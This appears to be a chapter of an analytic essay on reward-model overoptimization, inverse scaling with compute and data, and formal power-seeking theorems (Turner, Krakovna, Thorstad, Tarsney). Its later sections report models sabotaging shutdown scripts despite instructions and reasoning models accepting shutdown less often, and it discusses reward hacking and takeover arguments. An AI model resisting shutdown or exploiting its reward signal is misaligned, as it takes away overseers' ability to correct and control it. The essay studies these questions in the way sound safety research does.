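The proof doesn't provide a way to find the estimator, either. It starts with uniform guesses and corrects them wherever the prover could tell them from the true answers, until no large discrepancy remains. The finished estimator is efficient because few corrections are necessary. But each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to produce an equally good estimator, and only experiments can show whether it does.

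## Experiments that increase optimization, data or compute

Many a fortiori arguments assume that increasing a resource always moves results in the same direction. Researchers can test this by increasing the resource and measuring the results. The subset proof shows that the best achievable result never gets worse, but the result of a fixed procedure can. For example, a company that always hires whoever interviews best may hire a worse worker from a thousand applicants than from ten, because the larger pool is more likely to include someone who interviews very well but can't do the job.

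### Picking the best of n answers

Developers of language models use a similar procedure called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then selected answers by a small model's score and checked how the gold model rated them. The gold score rose at first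 and later fell, following the formula

R = d(a − bd).

R is the average gold score, measured from zero for the model's ordinary answers. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from ordinary ones as a group. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The number a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are round numbers for illustration, the formula gives these values:

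| Answers per question (n) | d | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | −0.49 |

The reward peaks when d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to its starting level when d = a/b = 4. Someone who stopped testing at n = 100 would see only improvement. The last two rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, but they tested no further. They also warn that the formula may not hold for AI systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

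Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores, produced a similar rise and fall. The formula is R = d(a − b ln d), and both the rise and the fall take much more KL divergence than with the other method, so that distance can't be used to compare the two. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so at these sizes, at least, the larger model did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster.

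Expected true reward can keep rising as selection on an imperfect proxy gets stronger. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The expected true reward is then always half the proxy score, so an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true reward of 3.

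Gao and colleagues therefore looked for another cause of the fall. They suspect that strong selection favours unusual answers, for which the reward model's training is a poor guide. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports a proof that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The example with normal noise shows that any such result must also depend on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

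### More cautious selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall by pointing out that n does two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, but also that a bad answer with a mistakenly high score is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy is, without constants and logarithms,

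C/n + ε√n.

C is larger when the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 for n = 10, 0.20 for n = 100 and 0.33 for n = 1,000. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the shortfall rises, so Huang and colleagues also construct worst-case examples in which it does.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, chooses at random among answers that score above a threshold, favouring the higher ones, and limits how much it can raise any answer's probability. Suppose the limit is a factor of 100, and once in a million attempts the model writes an absurd answer that the reward model scores highest. With n = 10 million, best-of-n will almost certainly find and return this answer. Inference-time pessimism will return it for only about one question in 10,000, however many answers it examines.

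This gives the method a guaranteed minimum performance that doesn't drop as n grows, although its actual performance can still decline towards that minimum. Huang and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method a little, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but didn't look for the best n.

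In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction for a new answer is poor, they treat the answer as unfamiliar and lower its score. On the same kind of school problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at n = 512.

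On a set of reasoning tasks unlike anything the second network had been trained on, strong selection on the reward model's scores did more harm than good. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. With the penalty, it was 11.0 percent. Yu and colleagues got the best result, 22.1 percent, by ignoring the reward model's scores and picking the most familiar answer.

### How much optimization the data can support

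More training data makes a reward model safer to optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from did little better than chance, and that more comparisons raised the true reward, but they found no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The gain that developers can attain is roughly proportional to

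√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When K is below ln M, optimization is the bottleneck and more data brings little. When K is above ln M, the data is the bottleneck, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. By this formula, 500 times as much data supports about twice as much divergence and about 40 percent more gain. This is the kind of interaction that the check on combined grants looks for, since each resource is worth more when the other is plentiful.

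Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each amount of data, they picked the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. This peak reward rose steadily with the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment barely distinguishes between them, but it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M.

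They also prove that no selection procedure can beat a limit of this form, even with unlimited optimization. The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models can generalize between similar answers, which the assumption rules out, so the theorem is not a conservative limit on them, even though its formula describes the experiments well.

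### Unlimited computing power and a fixed amount of text

Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer with unlimited data and limited computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, because the computing power used to train language models grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. They used only 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and asked how well a model could learn from them with unlimited computation. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the next token in text it hasn't seen.

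With the standard recipe, more compute eventually made the models worse. Training on the same text too many times or making the model too large raised the loss, because the models overfit their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues restored steady gains by increasing weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero and discourages this overfitting. The largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount. With this and other settings tuned for each size, the loss fell every time the model grew, following the formula

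loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the loss approaches 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got a loss below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of only three separately trained models of 300 million parameters each, so 3.43 is not the best that unlimited computing power could extract from this text. They estimate that adding more and more such models would lower the loss to 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings, and that enlarging the models as well would lower it to 3.17. At a loss of 3.17, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent at 3.75. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17.

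These limits are extrapolations from groups of at most five models, each with at most 1.4 billion parameters. In Norton's terms they are limit properties, so they don't depend on imagining an infinite model. The improvement doesn't depend on the extrapolation either, because the best group Kim and colleagues trained did as well as the standard recipe would with nearly four times as much text.

A large group of models did better when each member was trained with about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model, even though this made each member overfit more. Models trained separately can pick up different patterns in the text, and averaging their outputs combines those patterns. A developer who tuned the settings for one model and then trained many copies with them would get a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.27.

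### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model write out more reasoning before it answers. This usually improves the answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find out where it makes them worse.

In one task, a model must count its fruits after reading that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability or fragments of computer code. The answer is always 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with mathematical distractions and to about 80 percent with code. When asked to reason longer, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with mathematical distractions and improved with code.

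In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few real students' grades to the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not reduce performance on standard arithmetic tests. Because they were looking for failures, their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often it does.

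They also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. Most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. A developer who tests a model only with short reasoning therefore can't assume the result is conservative for long reasoning.

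It is harder to establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A commenter on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, an online summary of the research, suggested that a confused model might both reason for longer and get the answer wrong. This is a good objection to one of the experimental designs, in which Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. DeepSeek R1's largest decline, from 70 to 30 percent with five mathematical distractions, appeared only in this design. In the other design, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning and averaged all the answers. Confusion that arises by chance can't explain differences between those averages, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task fell in this design too.

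Later studies support parts of both accounts. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the comparison of short and long answers on four benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With misleading material added, they were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This comparison is open to the same objection. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that long answers often begin with a mistake from which the model struggles to recover, which would explain the pattern even if length itself does not reduce accuracy.

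*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) avoids much of this problem by testing what a model would answer at successive points in the same reasoning. For the six models studied, most of the later steps did not change accuracy. By the end, average accuracy was 1.8 percentage points below its peak on a mathematics benchmark and 17.0 points below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of these gaps may come from the method, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

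More computation still tends to improve results on hard problems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading models improved with more computation on all seven benchmarks it covers. The gains from going beyond the usual amount of computation were substantial in advanced mathematics and computer security but much smaller in health and software engineering. Some of the extra computation was used for repeated attempts, so these results don't show that a longer single attempt is always better.

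### When more examples raise the error

More examples can make a learner worse, even though unlimited data may seem the safest assumption. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows this with one of the simplest methods in statistics. The learner predicts a number by multiplying each of d facts by a weight and adding up the results. It chooses the weights that best fit n examples, and if several sets of weights fit perfectly, it takes the smallest weights.

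The problem occurs when n is close to d, which is called the interpolation threshold. The learner then has barely enough weights to fit every example exactly, including the random errors in the data, and those weights may have to be very large. Small weights are enough when there are far fewer examples than weights, and when there are far more, the learner can't fit them all and the random errors largely cancel out.

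The table shows the average error, calculated with standard formulas, for 1,000 independent facts when random noise makes up about 1 percent of the variation. A learner that ignored the facts would have an error of 1. The last column is for a learner that also penalizes large weights, with the penalty's strength tuned for each number of examples.

| Examples | Error without a penalty | Error with a tuned penalty |
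|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty, going from 900 examples to 990 makes the error almost six times as large. The extra data hasn't removed any options, since the learner could discard 90 examples and return to an error of 0.19. With the tuned penalty, it can use all 990 and do better still. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that such tuning can eliminate the rise in error for linear regression and reduce it for neural networks. It leaves open whether tuning always works for less regular data or other kinds of model.

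Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in deep neural networks in 2019. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) explains that if two medium-sized networks train for the same large number of passes over their data, the one with less data sometimes does better. Wrong labels strengthen the effect, and stopping training early weakens it. Experimenters often choose conditions that make the effect easy to see. For instance, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes image classifiers that train for up to 4,000 passes on data with 15 percent of the labels deliberately wrong.

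According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers don't expect the effect when they use common techniques such as early stopping, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. The effect refutes the claim that more data always helps, but it gives little reason to expect more data to harm a well-tuned language model.

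### Which arguments depend on which claim

Optimists are right that extra resources never lower the best achievable result, but to turn this into a forecast, they also have to explain how anyone will find the procedure that achieves it. Kim and colleagues could tune their models because they could measure the loss on unseen text. A developer who uses best-of-n sampling usually sees only the proxy score, which can keep rising after the true reward has started to fall. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the true reward peaks, especially for an individual question. The developer then needs a method that limits the damage or an independent way to check the answers.

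A different optimistic argument holds that an existing model, using a fixed procedure, will become more accurate or better behaved if it thinks for longer. Experiments by Gema and colleagues show that this isn't true in general.

The argument that stronger optimization of a flawed proxy eventually does harm is also about a fixed procedure that keeps the same proxy and optimizes it harder, as in the earlier example with three actions. Gao and colleagues' measurements support this argument over the range they tested. But developers can stop early, collect more comparisons or replace the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add bd ln k to the final reward. A pessimist therefore has to explain why developers would fail to notice the decline or would continue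 despite it. One explanation would be that the system manipulates its reward model, but these experiments didn't include such a system.

A decline in one procedure's results with more data or longer reasoning can't establish the best result that any procedure could achieve. Sceptics therefore need further evidence when they treat such a decline as a sign that AI is reaching its limits, as they sometimes do. Even a procedure that improves steadily towards a limit doesn't show where the limit for all procedures lies, as the three small models that beat 3.43 demonstrate.

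## Power-seeking theorems and the step from optimal to trained agents

An AI system might resist shutdown or try to gain money and influence even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, because these things help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In its best-known statement, Nick Bostrom argued that such things would be useful for a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Several researchers have since tried to formalize the idea mathematically. One of the best-known theorems assumes a perfect optimizer, so its conclusion may not hold for the weaker optimizers that people actually train.

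### An agent with ten possible futures

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. The agent adds up the rewards it expects, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of its full value, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

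Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which it can go straight to any of nine end states, and stay there, has a power of 9/10, the average of the highest of nine draws.

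Now suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it choose among those nine end states. Shutdown is a tenth end state with its own random reward, and the agent is so patient that only the reward of its end state matters. An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the ten is equally likely to have it, so the agent avoids shutdown in nine draws out of ten, even though it has no built-in aversion to being shut down.

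Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on how likely each reward function is. They take any reward function and permute it, assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. Ten different rewards can be assigned to ten end states, one of which is shutdown, in 3,628,800 orders, and exactly a tenth of these give shutdown the highest reward. The general proof starts with a reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the rewards of shutdown and some other end state, which makes the other state best. Each permutation that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with its own permutation that favours carrying on, so at least as many permutations favour carrying on as favour shutdown.

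The theorem requires more than a larger number of options. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose going left gives the first of three prizes for certain, while going right offers a choice of two gambles. One gives a 70 percent chance of the second prize and a 30 percent chance of the third, and the other reverses those odds. If two prizes are worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, left is better in two of the three possible arrangements, although right offers more choices. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but Turner and colleagues prove a version that is much easier to apply for perfectly patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. It covers the video game Pac-Man, for example, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest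 ghost, because a dead player can reach only one final state.

They also show that seeking power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, the optimal agent goes to a state with a power of 2/3 twice as often as to a state with a power of 3/4, because the latter is a detour for most goals. They do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalize.

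### When training has found only some of the options

Suppose that during training the agent has seen the shutdown state and only k of the nine others, and that it picks the best state it knows. It then avoids shutdown with probability k/(k + 1).

| Other end states the agent knows | Chance that it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0% |

With k = 1, the agent shuts down half the time. Optimality is not a conservative assumption here, because the conclusion is a prediction about which option an agent picks. The error can also go the other way, since an agent that knows the nine other states but has never discovered how to shut itself down will avoid shutdown every time.

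An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives an example of the same problem. One state leads to two end states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With random rewards as before, the formula gives the second state more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two hidden end states, so for this agent the second state is worth only 1/2, less than the first. They compare this to a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but it seems wrong to say that a player has the power to win.

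Turner later regretted focusing on optimal policies. In an online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that thinking about them at all was misguided, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex. Ngo knew almost nothing about how to play the video game StarCraft optimally, but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it. Turner defended the theorems as work on a relaxed problem and pointed out that some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Ngo replied that almost none of those proofs apply to the methods behind any interesting agent. In a later note, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error".

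Turner conceded that the theorems were not informative about optimal policies for a reward function, but he still thought they were for goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. The original defence fails because a relaxed problem can't show what a particular agent will choose.

### Dreamland

Even for an optimal agent, the figure of 90 percent depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller adds ninety harmless end states to the example, such as ninety ways of counting sheep, and gives each its own random reward, there are a hundred end states in total. The optimal agent then chooses one of the harmless additions 90 percent of the time, one of the nine original alternatives to shutdown 9 percent of the time, and shutdown 1 percent.

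Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a problem of this kind against the theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. He argues that if defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then teaching agents about Dreamland is an easy technical fix for the danger. If they instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly, they abandon the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely.

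The second reply is more plausible. If the ninety dreams always share a single reward, they count as one state, and the agent enters them only one time in eleven. But the same reasoning may apply to the nine original states. If they differ only in ways that no likely goal depends on, they should also count as one state, and the agent will shut down a third of the time. A defender can reasonably answer that a computer can affect the world in many more ways that matter to some goal when it is running than when it is switched off. But this is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

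Dreamland may not be much of a fix in practice either. An agent that values counting sheep has a reason to keep its computer running and to stop people from unplugging it. Thorstad's model leaves out this incentive because it assumes nobody can remove the agent from Dreamland.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are n permutations of the setting that each make B more likely than A. The permuted settings must also be permissible, and no two may be the same. When these conditions hold, at least n times as many of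 the permissible permutations of any setting favour B as favour A.

In the ten-state example, A is shutdown and B is the other nine end states. The optimal agent is ninefold retargetable, because swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any other state redirects it. An agent that knows only k of the others is k-fold retargetable, which again gives k/(k + 1). The theorem therefore also covers agents that fall short of optimal, and its result depends on how many outcomes a change of setting can redirect the agent to. Many procedures that don't maximize anything are retargetable too. For example, swapping rewards redirects an agent that chooses at random among all states with a reward above 0.5. A procedure that always chooses shutdown, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable.

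Retargetability also depends on ability. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must get past deadly traps and leave the first room to find most of the treasure. The learning program DQN never left that room, so no choice of rewards could direct it to treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later program that explores much more thoroughly, is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will in general be more retargetable, so agents will tend more strongly to seek power as they improve. If they are right, the fact that weak agents are harmless is poor evidence that strong ones will be.

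The theorem still counts every permutation equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Most telephone calls reach the person the caller wanted, even though nearly all numbers belong to strangers. Developers can likewise direct a retargetable agent to safe outcomes as well as dangerous ones, so the risk depends on how well they can direct it. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are not concerning if the AI shares human interests, but they point out that nobody yet knows how to ensure this for highly intelligent agents. To apply to real systems, the argument also has to assume that training gives an agent internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals, which they describe as speculation.

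### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered how training narrows down an agent's goals. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

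Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. By assumption, it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so swapping the rewards of two new states doesn't affect whether a goal is compatible with training. Suppose the agent would shut down under some compatible goal. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces another compatible goal, under which the agent stays on. If there are n states of this kind, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is again 90 percent when n is nine.

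The swap works partly because the model gives the shutdown reward only once, whereas a state that the agent can revisit gives its reward repeatedly. If γ is 0.9, staying forever in a state up to 22 steps away is worth more than a single immediate visit to a state with the same reward. The swap also depends heavily on the model ruling out negative rewards. If every state had a negative reward of roughly the same size, shutting down would end the losses, and a patient agent would shut down under every permutation.

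They also assume that training picks uniformly at random among the compatible goals. The no-free-lunch theorem makes a similar assumption about unseen cases, and is open to a similar objection. If the rewards of new states were unrelated to the rewards in training, an agent would want something arbitrary whenever it reached a new state. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and carried over to new levels in a regular way. An agent's inductive bias affects how it extends its goals, and could make it avoid shutdown more or less often than the theorem suggests.

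The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, even in a situation unlike any it has met. Krakovna and Kramar list most of their simplifying assumptions and call for work that relaxes them.

| Theorem | How the agent chooses | Which goals count |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Optimally for its reward function | All permutations of any reward function |
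| Turner and Tadepalli | By any procedure that a change of setting can redirect | All permissible permutations of any setting |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Optimally for the goal it has learned | All goals compatible with training, each equally likely |

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

None of these theorems accounts for what developers are trying to do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad called this "designer neutrality" and made it one of five objections. He argued that the theorems establish at most that developers need to use some judgement, and that the important question is what will happen given the judgement they do use.

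Thorstad's most important objection is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open, which falls short of what an argument for catastrophe requires. That argument requires many agents to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent might avoid shutdown because it wants to go on saving whales. In the ten-state example, none of the nine other futures has to involve harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents.

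In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that permutations of an agent's values reveal little about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. If the list also includes blackmailing and murdering her, most permutations make him a criminal, but a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He is right that counting permutations doesn't yield a probability, but he has weaker evidence on whether training gives AI systems values as firm as his. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it replied that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can identify an obvious moral problem when someone points to it, but it doesn't show how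 the model would act if it had that goal and real power.

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also raised a "wise fool" problem. He argued that theorists imagine AI wise enough to overpower humanity but model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which can't even capture human thought. This objection has less force against Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which covers any procedure, however sophisticated, that a change of setting can redirect. The objections about designers and the extent of power-seeking also apply to their theorem.

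### What follows from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices an ideally rational agent would be likely to make. He finds that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. An agent is biased towards an act, in this sense, if it is more likely to choose that act than if it picked at random from the available acts. An agent biased towards one of ten acts may therefore still probably choose another.

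Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. These can coincide with having more choices later, as they do in the ten-state example, but they needn't. He also distinguishes between whether something would be useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. One of the three may not hold either, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

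Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He considers agents that maximize expected utility, itself a disputed idealization, and assumes that their utilities are random and favour no outcome in advance. He compares situations by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about in them. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may accept some disadvantage or risk to get there.

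Survival seems to fit this pattern, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney acknowledges that this is somewhat idealized. The idealization matters for shutdown, because an agent that has defied a shutdown order can no longer bring about the outcome in which it obeyed.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power, or by anything else, can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With one option, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. With the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, and the rest have a probability of about 8 percent each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

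| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, nine worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that accepts every outcome but one favors the option that makes the bad outcome less likely, while an agent that accepts only one outcome favors the option that makes that outcome more likely. We can't say which option a trained agent will probably choose without knowing which kind of agent training tends to produce.

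This difficulty disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table could then get a utility of 1. No alternative could be better, because absolute power includes every lottery that any other situation offers. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's result therefore doesn't depend on an agent getting absolute power.

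What an agent must risk or give up to get power still matters. Suppose an agent can either take an outcome worth 0.6 for certain or bid for absolute power, which is worth 1 if the bid succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Power is therefore a better predictor of behaviour for an agent that could take over easily and reliably than for one among many rivals.

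Tarsney doesn't assume that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza are all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete. Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so a theorem can be relevant to safety without predicting that power-seeking is nearly certain.

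### Tests on language models

Researchers can also observe how trained systems behave, which requires no assumptions about optimal policies or random goals. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Several leading models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. The sabotage rate reached 97 percent in some conditions.

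Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and that the models might have interpreted finishing as more important to the user. When the two researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. In the later Palisade experiments, clearer instructions also made a difference, but so did wording that suggested self-preservation. The effect of that wording is harder to explain by conflicting instructions alone.

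The more innocent explanation is still close to instrumental convergence. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its task is treating staying on as a means to another goal. People mainly disagree about how easily developers can prevent this, and a theorem based on counting permutations can't settle that question.

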